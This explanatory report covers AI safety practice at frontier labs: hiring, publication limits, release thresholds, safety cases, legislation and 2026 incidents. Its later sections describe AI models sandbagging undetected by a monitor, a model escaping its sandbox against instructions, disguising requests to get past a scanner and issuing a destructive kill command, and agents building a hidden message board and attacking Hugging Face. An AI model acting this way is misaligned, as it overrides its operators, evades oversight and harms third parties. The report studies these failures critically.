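| OpenAI: Program Manager, Safety (13 May) | Safety Systems | Tracking risks and fixes for launches | Complex projects; content moderation | Thorough reviews; repeatable processes |
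| OpenAI: Technical Lead, Safety Research (online in June) | Safety Research | Setting and leading new research directions | Four or more years in AI safety | Evaluations that the new hire develops |
| OpenAI: Researcher, Agent Safety (online in September) | Agent Safety | Turning incidents into training and tests | Research or engineering; safety experience unnecessary | Fewer harmful actions by agents |
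| Anthropic: Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment (30 June) | Alignment Science | Experiments on risks from powerful future systems | Engineering; some research | Contributions to papers and safety policy |
| Anthropic: Technical Program Manager (online in January) | Safeguards | Running classifiers for launches | Several years managing AI deployments | Protection within limits on compute and delay |
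| Google DeepMind: Research Engineer (14 August) | AGI Safety and Alignment | New alignment methods; control of agents | Degree or equivalent; three years' experience | Correct use of the research in products |
| Google DeepMind: Research Scientist (7 May) | Gemini Safety | Training and testing commercial models | PhD or equivalent; training language models | Smaller gaps in safety and fairness |
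| xAI: Member of Technical Staff (1 June) | Imagine | Moderation of images, video and audio | Rust programming; large moderation systems | Less harm without slowing the product |

### Other meanings of "safety"

xAI's *Manager, Safety Operations*, an undated vacancy that has since closed, is a content moderation job. The title could suggest work on catastrophic risk, as could xAI's statement that the manager will help by "minimizing existential risks". The manager leads analysts who enforce the rules on X and Grok, and oversees users' appeals. xAI prefers people who have managed such teams at social media companies, and warns applicants that they may have to look at pornography and violent threats.

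Labs also hire people to keep their own staff from getting hurt. OpenAI has advertised for someone to manage chemicals, ventilation and contractors, xAI for an environmental health and safety engineer in Memphis, and Anthropic for a health and safety specialist. Early in 2026 one job board listed both an OpenAI vacancy for misalignment research and a "Safety Lead" at Reflection AI, a smaller American lab. The title "Safety Lead" could refer to either research or workplace safety, so a count of vacancies with "safety" in the title would be a poor measure of hiring for research.

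The word "nuclear" in a job title also needs careful reading. In July, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 Anthropic openings for people to prevent misuse of AI, from explosives to financial scams. One was *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026). This analyst tries to stop people from using AI to cause radiological or nuclear harm, which takes different skills from running a reactor safely.

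The labs do not ask for experience in aviation, nuclear power or a similar industry in any of the nine job advertisements in the table. Anthropic wants its launch manager to know "safety-critical technical systems", but the examples it gives include content moderation.

OpenAI does look for safety engineers for its robotics work, where a machine could hit someone. The engineer hired through *Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics*, a job posting online in October, will write safety cases and lead hazard analyses. These use methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. OpenAI prefers candidates with deep expertise in product or system safety, in fields such as aerospace, cars and medical devices. It wants the engineer involved from the earliest stages of development, as Feakins and colleagues recommend for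 AI models.

OpenAI has an obvious reason to hire people who know the long-established safety standards for robots. Language models have nothing as settled, but the advertisement shows that OpenAI knows where to find expertise in safety standards. That makes it more striking that David Robinson never met anyone there with hands-on experience of aircraft or reactors.

In about 2024, Anthropic considered bringing in people from fields such as nuclear security and aerospace. In its job advertisement *Safety Cases Manager, Responsible Scaling Team, London*, it expected "valuable insights" from these and other fields, and planned a team that would combine them. But the requirements for the job were technical leadership, project management and a passion for AI safety. Anthropic may have hired people from those industries for other posts on the team.

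### What a team notices

People with different skills see different problems in the same event. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's live database. A specialist in reinforcement learning might collect similar incidents and train the next model to avoid them. A hazard analyst would ask why the agent had permission to delete the database. An interpretability researcher might check whether the model's activations represented the database as live. If the lab employs only the reinforcement learning specialist, its next agent will be more careful but will have the same dangerous permissions.

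Hiring can then make the gap permanent. Suppose that misuse and misalignment cause the same number of problems, and that a lab has eight specialists in misuse and two in misalignment. If each specialist finds one problem a month in their own field, the lab will record eight cases of misuse for every two of misalignment. A manager who hires in proportion to those records will keep the same ratio of specialists, and the next year's records will seem to confirm the decision. The lab can avoid this only by hiring some people to look for problems that are missing from its records.

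OpenAI's Agent Safety team, a mixed case, accepts people with no background in safety, who may notice things that specialists no longer see. But searching through incidents finds only failures that somebody has already recognised. People find other problems by looking for them. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, was one of the first people to notice that models were becoming aware of being tested, according to a letter he wrote with two colleagues. He later joined OpenAI. Such a discovery helps other labs only if the person who makes it is free to talk about it.

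### Counting what labs publish

No reliable count of the labs' safety research exists. The newest count, the 2026 estimate based on titles, missed much of Anthropic's alignment research. Earlier, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy counted 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. That count is a useful baseline but too old to show how the labs compare now.

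Even a complete count of published papers could mislead, because safety's share rises when a lab publishes less of its other research. Suppose that a lab publishes 100 papers in a year, 40 of them on safety. If it does the same research the next year but keeps half of the other 60 papers secret, safety's share of its published papers rises from 40% to 57%.

The advertisements also indicate whether publishing is part of the job. OpenAI expects its alignment researcher to publish results that advance the science, and Anthropic lists papers, blog posts and talks among its sample projects. Google DeepMind's AGI safety advertisement emphasises getting research into products and doesn't mention papers among the duties, although Shah and colleagues' 2025 paper shows that the company does publish safety research at length. The two launch managers and xAI's moderation engineer have no publishing duties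 either. Much of what they learn will probably stay inside their companies, even when it could help another lab avoid a mistake.

### Limits on speaking

When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years, he gave limits on publishing as one reason. He accepted that companies need some limits and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but he said the limits had "become too much" for him. He wanted to write independently about questions that affect the whole industry. Brundage worked on policy, where a paper is more likely to embarrass a company than to help an attacker, so the limits that frustrated him probably had little to do with security.

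Until May 2024, OpenAI also required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested shares, which were often most of their wealth. The practice became public after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, and OpenAI dropped it.

A more serious dispute began on 1 October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members: Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It later said that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment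 to safety* (2026).

The three replied on 8 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, described three rather different cases:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face with OpenAI's permission. As Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports, he says that OpenAI fired him for the way he communicated with METR, and told him so only verbally.
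- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning monitorable. He says that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and board members and senior executives knew about the work.
- Wang says that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

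So OpenAI's alleged reason in Wang's case did not involve her sharing anything outside the company. All three also deny leaking information for an article in *The Information* about how hard OpenAI's Astra model would be to monitor.

Their main criticism is that nobody at OpenAI can now tell what is allowed. The company was still writing the rules for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak worked on it, and they believe he followed the rules in place at the time. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni went further, writing on X that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo the company gave to NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

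Outsiders can't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't published the specific violations, METR declined to comment, and both sides have reputations to protect. An employer can have good legal reasons to keep such details out of the press, but these don't explain refusing to give the details to Korbak himself, if his account is accurate. The three may also have broken rules that were unclear.

The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up, whoever is right, as with Devin Kim's claim against xAI. The three ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI could do that without conceding anything about the dismissals.

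### Open results and secrecy

The best reason to publish safety research is that other people can find the mistakes in it. A lab that chooses which of its own results to release can mislead everyone without writing anything false. Suppose that it tests 20 safeguards, none of which works, and that each test has a 5% chance of a false success. The chance that at least one safeguard appears to work is

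$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If the lab publishes only the successes, readers will see a promising result but not the 19 failures. They need to know how many tests the lab ran and, ideally, to have enough data to repeat some of them.

Labs also need to share results because they all face some of the same problems. Researchers from across the industry joined Korbak and colleagues in writing a paper on monitoring chains of thought. If one lab moves to a design that nobody can monitor and gains an advantage, its competitors will feel pressure to follow. Companies can hardly agree to avoid such designs if their researchers aren't allowed to discuss them.

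But secrecy sometimes protects people. A detailed account of a jailbreak helps attackers until the lab fixes the flaw, and test questions about biological weapons can be dangerous in themselves. These risks justify withholding the prompt or the question, but rarely how often the attack succeeded. Computer security researchers often give a company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish it. This approach suits a jailbreak better than a flaw in how models learn, which a lab may not know how to repair in 90 days or at all.

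Commercial secrecy is harder to defend for safety results, because the public gains if a rival copies a method that makes models more honest. But safety methods can also improve the product. RLHF did both, so a lab that published it in full today would give its competitors a better chatbot as well as a safer one. Leaks can also do damage. Korbak and colleagues, who argue for openness, complain that the article in *The Information* undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

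Labs can avoid part of this conflict by letting outsiders use confidential material to check results without publishing the material or revealing how a model works. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, saw internal OpenAI records for the Hugging Face investigation, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. But evaluators need the lab's permission and depend on its staff to tell them which records are worth reading.

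Aviation has a way to protect people who share that kind of information. Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to a confidential system that NASA runs. They don't need their employer's permission. NASA removes identifying details before it publishes the lessons, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A similar channel for AI labs could let a researcher describe a dangerous failure to a trusted outside body without revealing the model's design.

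## What counts as done: release tests, thresholds and safety cases

A researcher's warning helps most before the lab decides its work is finished. Labs decide this when a model reaches the required test score or satisfies a checklist, when somebody accepts a safety case, or when researchers answer their original question.

### What each ending can establish

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for help with cyberattacks when someone tried to jailbreak it, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If the target were 90%, the lab could call this finished. A target like that is easy to check again on the next model, and a manager who wants to launch can't easily argue with it. But the score covers only the requests in the test. The lab still doesn't know what other attacks people will think of, or how much damage the 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse could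 do.

A safety case would start from a claim, for example that releasing Astra won't let a criminal gang shut down a power grid. The lab would divide this into smaller claims: the model refuses most requests for help with such an attack, a monitor catches most people who get past the refusals, and staff cut those people off in time. Each claim would need its own evidence. An assessor could then challenge the argument as well as the evidence, perhaps by asking about a gang that splits its attack into harmless-looking steps and spreads them over several accounts. OpenAI includes this danger in its threat model, but a refusal score can't measure it, because the model would be right to allow each step on its own.

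*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, which covers training as well as release. The explanation can still leave out a danger that nobody thought of. Doubts also add up. If a case needs five claims to be true, and an assessor is 95% sure of each, with independent doubts, the assessor's confidence in all five is only

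$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

So somebody who finds every page convincing may still be right to reject the whole.

A researcher might instead ask whether a model that has learned to refuse known attacks will also refuse kinds that nobody has invented yet. A good answer would be more useful than any test score because it would apply to future models. But nobody can schedule when it will arrive, and the answer may be no. Knowing the answer also doesn't make a model safe. For example, Shapira and colleagues worked out how biased ratings amplify flattery, but a lab that reads their paper still has to fix its ratings.

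### Astra's route to release

OpenAI makes its biggest release decisions under its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), which tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and continued testing.

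Some of the tests were too easy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen benchmark material in training, so it built a new version from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than Sol on this version too, and during the test it found and used two zero-days, flaws that the software's makers didn't know about.

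OpenAI's experts then set Astra to attack a well-protected browser and operating system. They supervised the model but weren't allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours Astra could take over the browser, but the experts then discovered that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to try the public version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. Its successful attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

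OpenAI then compared these results with its Critical threshold. A model meets the threshold if it can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI decided that Astra met the threshold and announced this on 1 September.

The wording is open to interpretation. OpenAI's experts had broken into one browser and one operating system, which may or may not count as "many". Irregular, an outside security lab, gave Astra 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, including attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have made a respectable case from Irregular's results, and OpenAI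 deserves some credit for not doing so.

Others had read the same definition and thought OpenAI was too slow to use the rating. In July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) asked whether those models were already Critical. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought they were under "a plain reading" of the threshold, since they had chained several zero-days together over a weekend. OpenAI didn't answer.

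### Numbers that still need interpreting

For biology, OpenAI has numerical thresholds, which it calls "indicative". It takes them from the scores of human experts. In the system card, OpenAI reports these results among its tests for the High level:

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if every refusal counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving practical problems in virology | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
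| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Lab knowledge that people rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The result in the last row depends on how refusals and deliberately limited answers are counted. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or deliberately limited its answers to another 16. Counting those 16 as wrong leaves its score at 38, well below the threshold of 48, while counting them as right raises it to 54, well above. OpenAI counts them as right because a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, and someone might bypass it. A middle estimate supports this choice. Astra got 38 of the other 44 questions right, or 86%, and the same rate on the 16 would bring its score to about 52.

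Astra crossed the threshold in three of the four tests for High, and OpenAI treats it as High. OpenAI calls this a precaution and says that studies of people working in real laboratories might change the conclusion. It may also retire two of the tests because models have come close to the maximum score. It has decided to retire two of its three tests for Critical biology and add three new ones, and Astra stayed below the threshold on all four tests in the new set. OpenAI has good reasons to replace stale tests, but this means that it chooses the tests used to judge its own models.

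Small tests add statistical uncertainty. In one test of self-improvement, Astra found the cause of 32 out of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research code, or 78%, which is below the threshold for High. If those bugs are a random sample of the bugs that matter, the true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 88%.

All of these tests also assume that the model isn't sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor reading Astra's chain of thought caught less than 11% of the questions that Astra failed on purpose. The monitor had caught nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

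OpenAI had to instruct Astra to do this, so the result shows that Astra can do it, not that it does so by default. But this ability makes some of the ratings less reliable than others. The Critical rating for cybersecurity is reliable because Astra can't fake a working attack on a browser. The lower ratings for biology and self-improvement rely partly on the assumption that Astra did its best.

### Safeguards and sign-off

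After rating Astra, OpenAI had to decide whether its safeguards were strong enough. It considered both the danger that people would use the model for attacks and the danger that the model would attack something on its own. Among other things, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities, and added a monitor that can stop the model mid-task.

The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The framework doesn't put a number on "sufficiently." When the current version came out, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called it clearly better than the old one but criticized it as a weak commitment because the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance.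 That criticism is fair, but a number would be hard to defend because nobody knows how many people would attack a power grid if a model helped them.

The decision followed OpenAI's usual chain, from the Safety Advisory Group to the company's leaders. As OpenAI explained when it introduced the system, the group assesses the remaining risk using two staff reports, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. For Astra, the leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The public gets only a summary of the safeguards report because the full version could help attackers.

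OpenAI released Astra and its system card on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The UK AI Security Institute had tested how easy Astra would be to monitor, but it had too little time for a deep analysis and couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent. OpenAI edited the card after release, expanding its account of what the alignment tests can't show on 9 September and correcting some health scores on 22 September after finding an error in how it had run the tests. It is good that OpenAI publishes such corrections, but customers who read the card on the first day had already decided with less information.

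OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause drew criticism at the time, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. Even so, its release decisions can depend partly on what competitors do.

### Anthropic's risk reports

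Early safety frameworks had a clearer stopping rule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in an early comparison of labs' policies, found that all three it examined set conditions for halting development and deployment if the lab's safeguards weren't good enough. One of them, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to stop if it couldn't provide them in time.

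Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, separated what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moved many of the strictest requirements into its industry recommendations. Anthropic now promises to delay development in narrower circumstances, chiefly when it has a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if one lab stopped alone, less careful developers would lead the field.

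Anthropic publishes risk reports every few months instead of using a simple pass-or-fail test. Each report describes what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and what Anthropic has done to reduce that risk, then estimates the risk that remains. This lets Anthropic consider risks that a threshold for one ability would miss, such as those from a fairly harmless model with access to many internal systems. But it gives the estimate as a word, such as "low" for the risk from misalignment when it released Claude Fable 5.1. A reader can't tell from this how high the risk would have to be before Anthropic held a model back.

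So both policies require judgement as well as test results, but at different points. OpenAI's staff have to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, while Anthropic's have to decide how much risk there is overall and whether the benefits justify it.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Both policies developed around the moment of release. By September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that waiting until then was too late for its strongest models. In August, it had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and revise the Preparedness Framework. On 28 September, it published guidelines for that evidence.

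OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* starts from the position that a lab should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the requirements in detail. The document has to deal with three subjects:

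- *Alignment during training.* The lab checks its training data, repairs tasks that a model could pass by reward hacking, and tracks whether the model notices that it is in a test and adapts to this.
- *Containment.* The lab secures the sandboxes (closed environments) in which the model works and the computers that run them, keeps attacking them to find weaknesses, and stores records of what the model did in a form that nobody can alter.
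- *Monitoring.* The lab has to catch the known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

A colleague then looks for holes in the argument, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and sets out both in a dissent report, to which the training team has to reply. The case then goes to several senior people, such as the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. OpenAI should also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone later discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw.

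凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds two requirements. The performance reviews of the managers in charge of a run should cover the run's safety case and any response to an incident. OpenAI should also be able to trace where it used the output of a model that turns out to be misaligned. If that model wrote training data or graded other models' answers, its faults may have spread to other models.

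The automatic pause is the best part of this. The Columbia engineers had to prove there was a danger before anyone would act, whereas here the run stops if nobody responds to an alert, and it can't continue until somebody looks at it. The dissent report takes little effort and makes disagreeing one person's job, so objecting doesn't take courage.

The veto is weaker than it looks. Since the July merger, OpenAI's head of safety systems has reported to an executive who is also responsible for research, and the other reviewers named in the guidelines are research leaders. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case, and auditors should get enough access to check it, but reports on the guidelines don't mention a veto for anyone outside management.

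OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity" at each new level of AI capability. Developers have to make the case in advance for a model that will gain new abilities during training. The case therefore has to rely more on containment and monitoring, which could work even if the developers are wrong about the model. A safety case is an engineering document, but writing one for such a model is still a research problem, and OpenAI is right to be open about its doubts.

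*Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) proposes a test for such promises. It argues that a checkable answer to who controls an AI system needs a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. OpenAI's guidelines do fairly well on this test. They give the veto to people in particular roles and call for a time limit on alerts, and OpenAI had already paused training runs that summer. McKee also wants each lab to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. If building time keeps getting shorter and checking time doesn't, the checks will eventually fail, whatever the lab has promised.

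### A stamp of approval

Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks safety cases are the wrong tool at present. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a plan in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development if it can't convince them.

A plan to keep developing models and stop just short of danger would face objections even if the auditors' tests always gave the right answer. The company might find it harder to stop in time than it expects. Even if it never deployed a dangerous model, nations or criminals could steal its methods for building one. A promise to stop later also gives rivals little reason to believe the company, whereas stopping now would be more convincing because the company would have to give something up.

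The other objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of causing a catastrophe is safe. Safety cases will be complicated and rest on unprincipled judgements, and there will be a lot of pressure to accept them. Westover expects companies to carry on as dangerously as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

OpenAI's guidelines partly meet the first objection, because they apply during training and so leave more room to stop before the danger point. The second is harder to answer. Safety engineers also worry about "paper safety", but they can at least check their safety cases against decades of accidents in their own industries. The best reply is that critics can challenge a written case. If it includes the assumption that the model isn't sandbagging, an auditor can ask for evidence, whereas an unwritten judgement can't be audited.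 But this only helps if an auditor who isn't satisfied can stop the run.

Westover would prefer blunter rules for now, such as a ban on using any model for AI research until it is six months old. A regulator could check compliance without judging whether a model is aligned. But the rule would delay safe models as much as dangerous ones, and Westover acknowledges that pausing for too long has downsides.

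### Safety scores that rise with capability

A test score may go up simply because the model got smarter, which is a weakness however the lab interprets the score. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens.

They collected the results of dozens of language models on common tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum which best captures the differences between the models. This gave each model $i$ one capability score,

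$$c_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the model's rescaled result on test $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that test. This single number accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the results. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and again by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means that the order is the same, 0 that the rankings are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

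Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability. Some measures of bias had little correlation with it. On WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, safety was strongly negatively correlated with capability, so more capable models were more dangerous.

If a lab had decided in 2024 to call its work on truthfulness finished at a certain TruthfulQA score, it could have reached that score by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress on safety. They recommend that designers of safety benchmarks report how strongly scores correlate with capability, and prefer benchmarks where the correlation is low.

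These tests still have some value despite the correlation. A model that repeats fewer myths because it knows more misleads people less. The labs with the most compute may also put the most effort into safety, which would make the two scores rise together even if neither caused the other. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety, since a test that scored models at random would have one too. But the study does show that a lab can't tell from a rising score whether its safety work had any effect.

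Several of the same researchers followed their own advice in 2025 with MASK, the honesty benchmark that xAI and Meta have used in their frameworks. TruthfulQA conflates a model's accuracy with its honesty, while MASK measures them separately. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and many leading models lied under pressure. So at least one important property doesn't improve automatically with scale, and a lab can detect this with the right test.

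Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that many didn't clearly define what they were supposed to measure. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models.

Astra is a recent example of why one score isn't enough. It is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and resists jailbreaks better, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as harder to monitor. An average of these three measures could go up while the lab was losing its ability to see what the model is doing. A lab can also pass a test by training on similar cases, as Anthropic did with blackmail, without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere.

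### Duties with a deadline

Governments have begun to write parts of this process into law. The duties below apply to developers of the most capable models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the state laws that take effect in January.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | Report by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
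| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | Incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, and independent audits | One audit a year from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025 | Assess very large-scale risks and decide whether they are acceptable; give regulators a report on each model | Report by release, with limited exceptions; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

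Following the EU's code is voluntary, but it is the easiest way for a company to show that it meets its binding duties under the AI Act.

These laws cover the documents at the end of the process much more than the decisions in the middle. Developers have to publish a framework, and in California they break the law if they don't follow it or if they make false statements about following it. But they write the framework themselves, and no law in the table sets a score that a model must reach or a level of risk that it mustn't exceed. A legislature also can't set a deadline for finding out how models generalise.

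The case for the laws is that they set a minimum standard for every lab they cover. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published frameworks before the law required them, but a less careful lab had no reason to. New York's fines of up to $1 million for a first violation are small for a company with over $500 million in revenue, though a public finding that it lied about safety could do far more damage. An employee who thinks a launch breaks the framework can now point to a legal duty, and California law protects employees who report it. The large labs can accept these requirements. OpenAI (2026) says its internal practices already exceed them, and Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls on the company's behalf for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do.

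The case against these rules is that they reward paperwork. If a company can get into trouble for breaking its own framework, it has an incentive to promise very little. xAI's change from numerical limits to "acceptable" risk may be an example. An incident report is also due in 72 hours, while a study of why the incident happened has no deadline, so a small team will write the report first. The audits in Illinois may not change this much, because an auditor can check that a lab ran the tests it promised but has no accepted method for checking that a model is aligned.

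Each argument is right about a different part of the work. For security, incident reports and tests of known dangers, people mostly know what good practice is, and a legal minimum will improve the worst labs more than it distracts the best. For alignment, a law can at most make a lab admit what it doesn't know. It would help if regulators also looked at what happens before release. OpenAI applies the process it designed for these laws to released models, but to internal use only in some cases, mainly where a model might get round human oversight.

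California may go further and set baseline standards itself, instead of letting each lab write its own. The state published recommendations that include this in November 2026, but they aren't law yet. California and Congress are also considering powers to order an emergency shutdown. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that, to work, these powers would need agreement on what evidence triggers them, a person with the authority to act, and a shutdown procedure that somebody has tried.

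## Two OpenAI incidents in 2026 and what the company changed

Twice in 2026, OpenAI had to interrupt its work because models it was using or testing internally got around their restrictions. In the first incident, a model built to work alone for very long periods escaped its sandbox during internal use. In the second, models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of the test environment and attacked the website Hugging Face. Proponents of the engineering view and the research view can both find support in these incidents.

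### The long-running model

In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a decades-old problem in geometry. The model could work on a problem for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong when the company began using the model internally, under monitoring.

One of its tasks came from a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the competition's rules required entrants to post theirs on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the competition's rules. Its sandbox should have blocked the upload, but after an hour the model found a way out. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. The leak did no obvious harm, but OpenAI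 couldn't undo it. The company quickly closed the entry, but other competitors had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cite it.

In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When an automatic scanner blocked it, it disguised what the scanner was looking for. It stated, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that controls that check one action at a time can allow every step of a plan that nobody would approve as a whole.

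OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this model to remember them. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at it. To check these changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One of the misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on the machine it was using, which did nothing only because it timed out.

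OpenAI then restored limited access. On the engineering view, this is close to how a repair should go. The company found the fault while few people were using the system, reproduced it, fixed it and tested the fix. It also found that better scores on the new tests correlated with safer behaviour in real use, so the improvement wasn't limited to the tests.

But the tests existed only because the model had already failed. OpenAI accepts this, writing that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and concludes that labs need to combine tests with close monitoring and an ability to stop. This approach works if the first failures are small and someone is watching, as was the case here.

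When OpenAI published this account on 20 July, it said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards by the long-running model since restoring access several weeks earlier. On the same day, OpenAI's investigators connected agents from one of its cybersecurity tests to the attack on Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the problems started in the spring, when the company was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. In many training tasks, agents were supposed to work offline and alone, but some found ways to reach the internet and to leave messages for each other on a shared internal service. An internal team noticed signs of both in late May.

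By 4 July, the agents were so active that the service crashed. The security team closed one of the holes and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the messages. The people leading the response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant, so OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July, agents had rebuilt the board and were back online.

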